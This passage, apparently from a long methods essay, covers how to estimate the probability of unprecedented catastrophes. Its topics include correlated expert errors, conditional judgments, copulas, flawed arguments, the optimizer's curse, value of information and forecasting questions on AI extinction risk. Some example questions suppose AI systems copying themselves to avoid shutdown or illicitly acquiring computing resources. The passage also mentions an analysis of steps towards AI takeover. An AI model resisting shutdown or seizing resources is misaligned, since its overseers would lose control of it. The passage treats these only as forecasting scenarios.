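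The figure of 0.06 is encouraging for anyone who multiplies several ratios from one expert. But it compares the experts with each other, so it doesn't measure any bias that the whole panel shares across questions. Most of the student editors in Phillips's experiment shared such a bias, overrating the evidence for the beginnings of words.

### How many experts a panel is worth

Asking more people is a poor way to reduce errors if their errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would be as informative as a group of dependent ones.

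Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. If we set the two equal and solve for m, we get

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. The limits are low even for moderate correlations:

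| Correlation of errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the error factor of 5 for the near miss in the worked example describes a single expert, the geometric mean of ten independent experts' estimates would have an error factor of 1.7. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.3, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 3.1. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe it as surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

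The formula assumes that the errors follow a joint normal distribution and average zero, and that all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), which uses the same model of errors, also assumes that nobody has prior information about the quantity. If every expert has the same constant bias, averaging doesn't reduce it, so the true limit is worse than 1/r. The assumption of normal errors can also fail badly. Cooke found that experts' percentage errors included such extreme values that their running average did not settle as he added more forecasts. Logarithms make such values less extreme, which is a good reason to apply the formula to the logarithms of ratios.

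The correlation in the formula must also be between the experts' errors, not their forecasts. Cooke points out that all forecasts of the volume of a volcanic eruption in cubic metres will be large, and all forecasts of the weekly growth of its dome in metres will be small. Experts' forecasts therefore correlate even if their errors don't. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If any of these are correlations between forecasts, using them in the formula would understate the panels' usefulness.

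Broomell and Budescu trace the correlations to what experts have in common. In their model, each expert forms an opinion from a weighted average of cues, such as medical tests or past prices, plus some random error. Experts agree more when the cues are correlated, which is the most important factor, and when they give the cues similar weights. They agree less when they are unreliable, so low agreement is not in itself a good sign.

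Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding a less accurate expert who relies on different information can improve an average more than adding a more accurate one who relies on similar information. Suppose one expert has an error variance of 1. Adding an equally accurate expert whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first expert's lowers the variance of the average to 0.9. Adding an independent expert with an error variance of 2 instead lowers it to 0.75.

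If experts disclose their data, an analyst can produce a more accurate estimate than the average of their conclusions. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose estimates are dependent because they share information. Suppose two experts each estimate a failure rate from ten tests, and six of the tests are the same. Averaging their estimates counts those six tests twice, so the result is only as accurate as an estimate from 12.5 separate tests. An analyst with the test records could count each of the 14 different tests once.

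Language models are an extreme case of correlated error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Thirty answers from different models, with a correlation of 0.59, would be worth 1.65. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the errors had cancelled, averaging could have reduced it by at least 74%.

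Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but did not change their shared error. An analyst who used the spread to measure uncertainty would have become far more confident for no good reason. The models were fairly small and ran without their extended reasoning modes, so larger models may have different correlations.

A similar limit applies when the experts give probabilities for an event. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, assumes that their log-odds follow bell curves, with a correlation of r once we know whether the event happened. If the experts are equally good and well calibrated, each should count with a weight of

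w = 1 / [1 + (n − 1)r]

on the log-odds scale, whereas treating them as independent gives each a weight of 1. Suppose the chances are even and ten experts each give odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. With a correlation of 0.5, Kahn's weights give 3.5 to 1, or 78%.

Kahn simulated ten experts with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and scored each way of combining their forecasts by the probability it gave to what happened. Treating the experts as independent matched the full model at a correlation of zero, but its scores dropped steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Averaging the probabilities did much worse than the full model at low correlations and about as well at 0.5. A plain average is therefore a safe choice for experts who share most of their information, but it loses much of what independent experts know.

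### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for overlapping evidence is to ask for conditional judgments. The experts judge the near miss, then the laboratory result given the near miss, and so on. This takes no more questions than before, but the questions get harder, and by the fourth the experts must take three earlier findings into account. Asking in a different order checks whether the answers are consistent. If the experts in the example start with the laboratory result, their ratios should be 3 and then 2, which again multiply to 6. If they answer 3 and then 4, the product is 12, which contradicts their earlier answers.

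Conditional ratios are also harder to replace. If the report of the near miss turns out to be false, the analyst has to delete its ratio of 5 and also raise the laboratory result's ratio from 1.2 back to 3, because the 1.2 was conditional on that report.

The analyst can also ask the experts for one joint ratio for the near miss and the laboratory result. This takes fewer questions, but the experts have to combine the evidence in their heads, which people did badly in the early experiments. It is reasonable for two or three closely related items, but a single ratio for all the evidence is little better than a bare opinion.

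Grouping the evidence under an intermediate variable makes the reason for the overlap explicit. In the example, the variable could be whether the prototype has a fault. The experts then judge six probabilities instead of two ratios: the probability of a fault under each hypothesis, and the probabilities of the near miss and the laboratory result, each with and without a fault.

Grouping also limits how strongly the evidence can support a hypothesis. Suppose a fault has a probability of 60% if the technology is dangerous and 10% if it is harmless. Even proof of a fault would have a likelihood ratio of only 6. If the tests bear on the hypothesis only through the fault, a hundred bad results from the same prototype can't have a combined likelihood ratio above 6. The analyst still has to assume that the near miss and the laboratory result are independent once we know whether there is a fault.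 Even the Digital Consciousness Model, which arranges its evidence in layers, relies on such assumptions.

Discounting takes less work. The analyst raises each ratio to a power between 0 and 1, and Kahn's weight is a natural choice for that power. With two items and a correlation of 0.5, the power is 2/3, and 15 to the power 2/3 is 6.1, close to the correct joint ratio. But the analyst needs a value for the correlation and has to decide which items overlap. Applying the same correlation to all four items lowers the power to 0.4, which also discounts the independent evidence and reduces the probability to 2.9%. Discounting also cannot represent items that are stronger evidence together than the product of their ratios implies.

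None of these four remedies deals with shared mistakes, but the analyst can account for those with a copula, a function that links the distributions of several inputs without changing any individual distribution. With the normal copula, a common choice, the computer draws correlated values from bell curves, one for each input. It converts each value to a percentile and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding input's distribution. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas, among other tools, for modelling AI risk.

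With lognormal inputs, a normal copula gives the same result as the variance formula, so in the worked example it widens the range to between 0.6% and 78%. It doesn't correct double counting, so the median would remain 13.2% even if A and B were two reports of the same event. Normal copulas can also understate how often several inputs are extreme together, because their most extreme values are nearly independent unless the correlation is perfect.

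A copula needs a correlation for every pair of inputs, or 6 for four ratios and 45 for ten. There is rarely enough data to estimate them. According to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022), the number of past cases needed to learn how to combine experts grows exponentially with the number of experts if their information can be related in any way, but doesn't depend on the number of experts if their information is conditionally independent. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases, so the correlations have to come from judgment too.

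People can judge correlations with some success. In the experiments in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), correlations that people stated directly varied less than those derived from their answers to other kinds of question. Training and experience with the variables helped somewhat, and averaging one person's answers from several methods could also help. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, averaging across experts generally improved the estimates much more than averaging across methods, and averaging only across experts who did well individually improved them most. Finding those experts requires questions with known answers.

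## Errors that varying the inputs does not reveal

A structural error is a mistake in how a model combines its inputs or in what it leaves out. For example, the analyst may have multiplied numbers that should have been added, or forgotten a route to the catastrophe. Every run of a Monte Carlo simulation repeats the mistake, so the range of results does not reveal it.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives two examples from physics in which experts gave a range and the right answer was far outside it. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating.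 The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

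In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is unlikely, again with a probability of one in a thousand. The total is

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Varying the report's inputs would not reveal this. If better inputs made the calculated risk ten times higher, the total would rise by only 0.9%.

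A more extreme figure comes from the debate about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so 10⁻⁴⁰ can only describe the risk assuming the physics is right.

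A small chance of a flaw hardly affects larger probabilities, because the total can't differ from the calculated figure by more than P(not-A). A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would change the 13.2% in the worked example by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a product of judged ratios is far more likely to have a flaw than a published physics calculation. If there is an even chance that the near miss and the laboratory result overlap as described in the previous section, the probability is halfway between 13.2% and 5.7%, or 9.4%.

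Two numbers in the formula have to be judged. To estimate one of them, P(not-A), Ord and colleagues start from retractions. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and judging each. An error rate of one in a thousand for each simple calculation seems reasonable to them, given that hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

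Small error rates add up in a long argument. A safety analysis for the RHIC, an American accelerator, concluded in about 30 steps that the risk of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The analysis did contain a flaw. Physicists had taken the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety, but observers would find that their own planet had survived even if most planets did not. The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Their corrected analysis lowered the upper bound on the risk to one in a trillion per year.

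The other number, P(X | not-A), is harder to judge, and Ord and colleagues think few people would claim to know it. The probability someone would have given X before reading the report is a better starting point than a high value chosen out of modesty. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines a friend who knows little about supervolcanoes and therefore gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Setting P(X | not-A) at 5% for the same reason would raise the report's estimate of one in a billion to one in 20,000.

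The value assumed for P(X | not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, can decide whether an experiment looks acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, limiting expected deaths from the LHC to 1,000 meant keeping P(X | not-A) × P(not-A) below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not-A) would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

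Critics worried that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. That answer does not apply to the LHC, because physicists had described possible mechanisms. A second argument for safety does help. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, though arguments that share an assumption offer less protection.

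### The top of a ranked list

An estimate can also be too high because of how it came to our attention. If someone estimates many risks and ranks them, the overestimated ones tend to rank too high. The estimate for the top risk is therefore probably too high, even if errors are equally likely in either direction. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, June 2026) simulates a researcher who ranks 100 threats to humanity. The true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of one in 10 million, so threats above a given probability become ten times rarer whenever that probability rises tenfold. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.

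Over several thousand runs, the top-ranked threat typically had an estimated probability of about 1% and a true probability of about one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000. We should expect roughly this, because the top-ranked threat usually has one of the largest errors. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre, which here is a factor of 100,000.

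He then varied the assumptions. The overestimate was by a factor of about 1,000 with 10 threats and about a million with 1,000 threats. Each additional order of magnitude in the standard deviation multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100. Raising the exponent to 4 made little difference, and lowering it to 1.5 reduced the overestimate somewhat. Even if the researcher underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the estimate for the top threat was still about ten times too high. The overestimate disappeared only when he combined several favourable assumptions.

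The power law is, by titotal's own account, the part of his argument most likely to fail. Power laws approximately describe earthquake sizes and deaths in terrorist attacks, but those examples compare events within one kind of hazard, while he applies the law to differences between hazards. He also treats the errors for different threats as independent, and expects that allowing for correlation would weaken the curse.

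In the comments on titotal's post, dan.pandori objected that the parameters fully explain the result, because the true risks vary too little and the errors too much. The arithmetic supports this. On a log scale, the true risks have a standard deviation of only 0.43 orders of magnitude, against 2 for the errors, so real differences between threats account for less than 5% of the variance in the estimates. Jack_S noted that the model almost never produces threats that really are probable. Under this power law, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is one in a thousand.

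In reply, titotal lowered the exponent and the standard deviation to 1.5 each, and the median overestimate was still more than 100. For a broader test, suppose that both the true risks and the errors follow bell curves on the log scale, with standard deviations of t and e orders of magnitude. The highest of 100 estimates is then about 2.5 × √(t² + e²) above the average. On average, error accounts for a fraction e² / (t² + e²) of that distance, which is its variance share. The typical overestimate, in orders of magnitude, is therefore

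2.5 × e² / √(t² + e²).

The table converts the results into factors.

| Spread of true risks (t) | Errors of 0.5 (e) | Errors of 1 | Errors of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43, as in the simulation | 9 | 200 | 77,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 3,400 |

There is an overestimate in every case, but its size depends mainly on the errors. For comparison, the final odds in the worked example have a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude.

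The figure of two orders of magnitude comes from titotal's analysis of how widely people differ in surveys about extinction, mainly a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament. On some questions, the highest and lowest answers were 11 orders of magnitude apart. AI experts' answers about extinction within a few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Group medians were closer together. The median probability of extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

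The experts also differed less over the long term than over the short term. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100 were spread roughly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. That is a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude, which would produce an overestimate in the hundreds at most. Using a panel would reduce the errors further. Given the correlation of 0.39 between experts from the previous section, averaging the logarithms of ten estimates would lower a standard deviation of 2 to 1.35, and the overestimate in the top row from 77,000 to about 1,600.

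But disagreement is an imperfect measure of error. In a survey of the public that titotal describes, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million when respondents saw examples of rare events and had to complete the phrase "1 in X". At least one of those medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred, however closely the respondents in each group agreed.

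The simulation also assumes that the researcher does not correct for the curse. The charity evaluator GiveWell made a correction of this kind when it divided its estimate for a deworming programme by about 8, because the evidence relied heavily on a single trial. When titotal looked for similar corrections in estimates of existential risk, he found none.

A researcher who knew the power law and the size of the errors could use Bayes' theorem to correct each estimate. In the simulated world, a threat with a raw estimate of 1% has a median true probability of about 1 in 3 million. Its mean probability is much higher, about 1 in 85,000, because the raw estimate has a small chance of being right. Expected harm depends on the mean, so for that purpose the raw estimate is too high by a factor of about 850. The correction depends on the estimate, not its rank, so a 1% estimate would need the same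 correction even if somebody had examined that threat alone.

The prior is the natural place for this correction in a compound estimate. If the 1% in the worked example reflects how often such technologies cause catastrophes, it already pulls the estimate down. It does not if the experts chose the 1% after noticing that this technology looked dangerous.

The curse also affects the ranking when some estimates are less certain than others. In another simulation, titotal gave the estimates for 50 "grounded" threats errors of one order of magnitude and those for 50 "speculative" threats errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was really four times as dangerous as the speculative one. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* lists Ord's estimates, including about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered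 pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. The curse would tend to produce that order, but so would new technologies if they really were the greater danger.

### When rival models fit the evidence equally well

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes an assumption made so far, that the evidence determines a right probability. It calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because observations of orbits move everybody towards the same figure. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the essay claims, optimistic and pessimistic models predict everything seen so far equally well. The likelihood ratio between the models is then about 1, so the evidence never outweighs the prior.

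Suppose one model gives a catastrophe a probability of 50% and another gives it 1%. Someone who puts 80% of their confidence in the pessimistic model gets an overall probability of about 40%, and someone who puts 20% in it gets about 11%. If all the evidence fits both models equally well, neither person has a reason to change their confidence in either model.

People with different models may interpret the same event in opposite ways. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one side may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people can control them, and the other that the scare will lead to regulation in time. Similarly, experts who think that near misses prompt effective safeguards might give the near miss in the worked example a ratio of 0.5 instead of 5, which would lower the final probability from 13.2% to 1.5%. The experts' 90% range of 1 to 25 excludes 0.5, so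 the simulation gave that view almost no weight.

The essay also points out that if the catastrophe is defined as the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", no simulation of finite length can establish that a loss is permanent. Analysts can avoid this problem by estimating the probability of a dated event, such as extinction by 2100.

In a discussion of *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a critic imagines a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching. They could work out the danger from physics. The critic argues that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics likewise bear on the models behind estimates of AI risk, and that an ideal reasoner could use them to settle the matter. The essay's author replies that the inhabitants agree on how meteors do damage, whereas people who disagree about AI dispute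 the mechanism.

The critic has the stronger argument, at least about what is possible in principle. The author acknowledges that rival frameworks predict some facts with different accuracy, but expects their supporters to adjust them until they fit equally well. A model adjusted afterwards did not predict the facts, and under Bayes' theorem the adjustment lowers its probability. If one model gave a probability of 90% to what happened and the other gave 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.8. Ten independent observations like this give a combined ratio of about 360. Whether such observations exist for AI is an empirical question, and the essay's mathematics assumes the answer.

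But people rarely converge in practice. Participants in the 2022 tournament had a financial incentive to persuade one another, yet few changed their minds. The essay proposes that the two sides name an observable event that both expect to precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring computing resources worth $100 million, and agree beforehand what it would mean. Until they do, an analyst can report a separate estimate for each framework. Refusing to estimate does not remove the need to decide, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is an option, there is no alternative to working with imprecise and contested probabilities.

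### Checks that reach the structure

The most direct way to check for these errors is to build a different model from the same evidence. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits many types of distribution to data on war deaths. The probability of extinction ranges from astronomically low to about 5%, depending on the type of distribution and which part of the data it is fitted to. Varying the parameters of any one distribution would have missed most of that range.

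Similarly, titotal extended a power law fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and got a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. He advises against taking this figure seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths and he had to extend it over another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the probability would be at least 1,000 times lower.

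A rival model for a compound estimate might group the evidence differently or add a second route to the catastrophe, as one critic did with Joseph Carlsmith's chain of steps towards an AI takeover. Ideally, a second team builds the rival model without seeing the first team's result. Ord and colleagues also recommend dividing the assessors into a team that estimates the risk and a team that argues that there is danger, and having the two teams repeatedly criticise each other's work.

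It is quicker to leave out one component at a time. In the worked example, the final probability becomes:

| Evidence left out | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| A, near miss | 2.9% |
| B, laboratory result | 4.8% |
| C, simulation | 7.0% |
| D, safeguard test | 23.3% |
| A and B | 1.0% |

Leaving out the laboratory result tests the possibility that it is irrelevant, which would mean a ratio of 1. The tornado chart didn't test this, because the experts' range for the ratio was 1.5 to 6. The last row shows why related items should be left out together. If the near miss and the laboratory result both depend on one faulty prototype, nothing else in the model raises the probability above its starting point. But this check can't find a component that the analyst never included.

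Back-testing can reveal errors that varying the inputs does not, because it compares the method's estimates with known outcomes. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. According to titotal, Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives the first is stronger than he looked and more likely to survive the next.

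Varying the inputs would not have revealed this error. With chances anywhere from 40% to 60% at every stage, the product ranges only from 0.4% to 4.7%. If surviving the first stage had raised the chance at each later one to 80%, the product would have been 16%. Events with a probability of 2% happen one time in 50, so one surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, and testing the method takes many such forecasts.

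Even when the estimate concerns extinction, analysts can test parts of the method against known outcomes. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model that also predicts smaller, more common disasters gets their frequency right. To test for the optimizer's curse, titotal proposes asking a research group to rank quantities whose true values someone outside the group knows. The experts in the worked example could judge near misses with older technologies without knowing which of those technologies later caused a disaster. If near misses to which they gave a likelihood ratio of 5 were only twice as common among the dangerous technologies as among the harmless ones, the analyst should use a ratio of 2 instead.

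## Which uncertain inputs are worth more research

A better estimate of an input is useful only if it could change a decision or settle a disagreement, however much of the variance that input accounts for. In the worked example, the ratio for the near miss accounts for 49% of the variance in the log-odds. But suppose a government can afford only one of two precautions against the technology, which cost the same. One would halve the risk, and the other would cut it by a third. The first is better whether the risk is 1% or 60%, so learning the ratio for the near miss would make no difference to the choice. The choice depends on how well each precaution works, and uncertainty about that contributes nothing to the variance of the estimate.

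### The switching factor

Suppose the government can take a single precaution, which is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. The estimate is 13.2%, so the government should take it. An input's switching factor is how many times larger or smaller that input must be to reverse the decision, with the other inputs held at their estimates.

A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, or 0.0526. The posterior odds are 0.152, so they must fall by a factor of 0.152/0.0526, or 2.9, to reach that level. Because the posterior odds are the product of the inputs, every input has the same switching factor, and the inputs differ only in how plausible such a change is. The last column of the table uses the lognormal distributions from the simulation.

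| Input | Estimate | 90% range | Value that reverses the decision | Chance of a value at least that low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near miss | 5 | 1 to 25 | 1.74 | 14% |
| Prior odds | 1:99 | 1:297 to 1:33 | 1:285 | 6% |
| B, laboratory result | 3 | 1.5 to 6 | 1.04 | 0.6% |
| C, simulation | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.6% |
| D, safeguard test | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.6% |

Only the near miss and the prior can reverse the decision within the experts' ranges, and the prior can barely do so. The laboratory result would reverse it only if it provided almost no evidence, and the simulation only if it were evidence of safety.

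This test takes a minute and needs no simulation. But it leaves out the uncertainty in the other inputs and how bad a wrong decision would be.

### The value of learning one input

The expected value of perfect information about an input is the amount by which a decision would improve, on average, if we learned that input exactly before deciding. For an input X it is

average over X of [the best expected result given X] − [the best expected result without knowing X].

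To calculate it, we need to know what the precaution costs and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose it costs $1 trillion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of damage. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1/20, or 5%, as before. The simulation gave a mean probability of 19.6%, so without further research the government should take the precaution.

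Suppose the experts then learn that the ratio for the near miss is 0.8. We put that value into the model, keep the other four inputs uncertain and average the results to get a probability of 3.6%. The precaution would now prevent expected damage of only $0.72 trillion, so the government saves about $0.28 trillion by not taking it. If the ratio is 5 or 10 instead, the government takes the precaution, as it would have done without the research, and saves nothing. We repeat this for every possible ratio and average the savings to get the value of learning the ratio.

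| Input learned | Value that reverses the decision | Chance of reversal | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near miss | below 1.14 | 6.6% | $19 billion |
| Prior odds | below 1:530 | 0.6% | $1 billion |
| B, C or D | a sixth of the estimate | about 0.001% | about $1 million |

This test is stricter than the switching factor. The prior passed the switching test, but even if the experts learned that the prior odds were 1:297, the bottom of their range, the mean probability would still be about 8%. Uncertainty about the other inputs keeps the mean above the median.

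The value of further research also depends on the probability at which the precaution becomes worth taking. If that threshold were 0.1%, learning the likelihood ratio for the near miss would almost never change the decision.

Learning several inputs together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Learning both the near miss and the prior would reverse the decision about 14% of the time and be worth about $50 billion, compared with $19 billion for the near miss alone and $1 billion for the prior alone. Learning all five inputs would be worth about $100 billion. An analyst who values each input separately may therefore dismiss research on the prior that would be well worth doing once the near miss is settled.

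These figures are upper limits on what to spend, because real research rarely reveals an input exactly. They also depend on how the analyst treats the ratios. The weighting described earlier, which accounts for the evidence having occurred, brings the mean back to 13.2%, closer to the threshold. With this weighting, a near-miss ratio below 1.74 is again enough to reverse the decision. Learning that ratio would reverse it about 25% of the time, learning the prior about 10%, and learning any one of the other inputs about 1%. The order of the inputs stays the same, but research on the prior no longer looks pointless.

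### Motorcycle repairs

A decision can be robust even if the numbers behind it are rough. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) asked experienced mechanics in what order they would check the parts of a faulty motorcycle engine (*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*). For each of five symptoms, the mechanics also estimated the probability of each possible fault and how many minutes it would take to check.

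If exactly one part is faulty and each check is conclusive, the fastest order on average has a simple rule: check first the part with the lowest ratio of time to probability. To see why, take two parts, j and k, that come next to each other in the order. Let c be the time each takes to check and p the probability that it is the faulty one. Checking j before k instead of k before j changes the expected time by

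cⱼpₖ − cₖpⱼ.

If cⱼ/pⱼ is greater than cₖ/pₖ, this is positive and the two parts should change places. Repeated swaps put all the parts in order of their ratios.

When an engine idled poorly, one mechanic checked the idle speed first, then a clogged jet, an air leak and the accelerating pump. By his own estimates, the air leak was the fault 53% of the time and took only 15 minutes to check, while the jet was the fault 11% of the time and took 30 minutes. Following the rule, which puts the air leak first, cut the expected time from 50 minutes to 32. The average time saving across all the symptoms and the two mechanics who supplied rules was 14%.

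The two mechanics' time estimates differed by up to a factor of three, and they often disagreed about which fault was most common, perhaps because dealerships see newer machines than garages do. Because the estimates were so rough, Kalagnanam and Henrion gave every time and probability the same error factor and looked for the value at which the calculated order's advantage became doubtful. This happened at 2.5, where the lower end of the 70% range for the time saved reached zero. Even then, the mechanic's order had only about a 15% chance of being faster. They define an error factor by a 70% range, so their 2.5 is about 4.3 on the 90% definition used here.

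The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody timed repairs on real engines. The calculated order is the best possible one for the mechanic's own numbers, so no other order could beat it until errors were added. The mechanics may also have had aims other than speed. One preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine, and Kalagnanam and Henrion consider it plausible that mechanics had learned to take as long as a customer would tolerate. Still, the study shows why errors that make an estimate badly wrong can leave the choice between options unchanged. For example, if every time is wrong by the same factor, the best order stays the same.

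Graziadio and Wilson found that the potential value of the home test for lung disease was robust enough to justify another stage of evaluation, although the test's effect on hospital admissions was unclear.

### Scoring questions about AI risk

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may face different decisions or use different thresholds, but they can still ask what they would need to learn to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, developed a way to search for questions whose answers could change people's minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied it to whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In interviews, the researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their answer. From the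 interviews they wrote 75 questions with precise conditions for a yes or no.

They score a question by how much its answer is expected to change a forecaster's probability. Let U be the catastrophe and C the earlier event. The forecaster gives P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), which together determine P(U | not-C). The change from a probability p to a new probability q counts as

K(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

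a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The score is the expected change:

P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × K(P(U | not-C), P(U)).

Dividing a question's expected score by the score for learning U itself, whether the catastrophe happens, gives a percentage of the maximum. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If they do, her estimate rises to 28%, and if they don't, it falls to 15.7%. These changes score 0.0184 and 0.0061, which average 0.0104 when weighted by their probabilities. Learning U would score 0.50, so the question's score is 2.1% of the maximum.

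This score measures changes in belief, not the value of information for a decision. If Alice would support a precaution at any risk above 10%, the answer can't affect her decision, because her estimate would be above 10% either way (28% or 15.7%). If her threshold were 18%, the answer would have a 65% chance of reversing her decision.

Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, scored some of the questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative question of all, at 6.3% of the maximum, was whether by 2050 AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and the world would then fail to respond effectively.

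The comparison between the two sets of questions is more reliable than the ranking within each set. McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions, and some high scores came from one person. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be shutting many people out of things like voting, banking or the internet. It averaged 3.6% because one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% probability, would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Quick screening also worked badly for the experts. The team picked a question about AI systems buying goods by themselves at random from the bottom half of the first round, and it came second among the 2030 questions when 11 experts gave their own answers.

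The superforecasters also judged four of the best questions together. On average, they would be 10.7 times as concerned about extinction if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as concerned if none did.

### What would settle the disagreement

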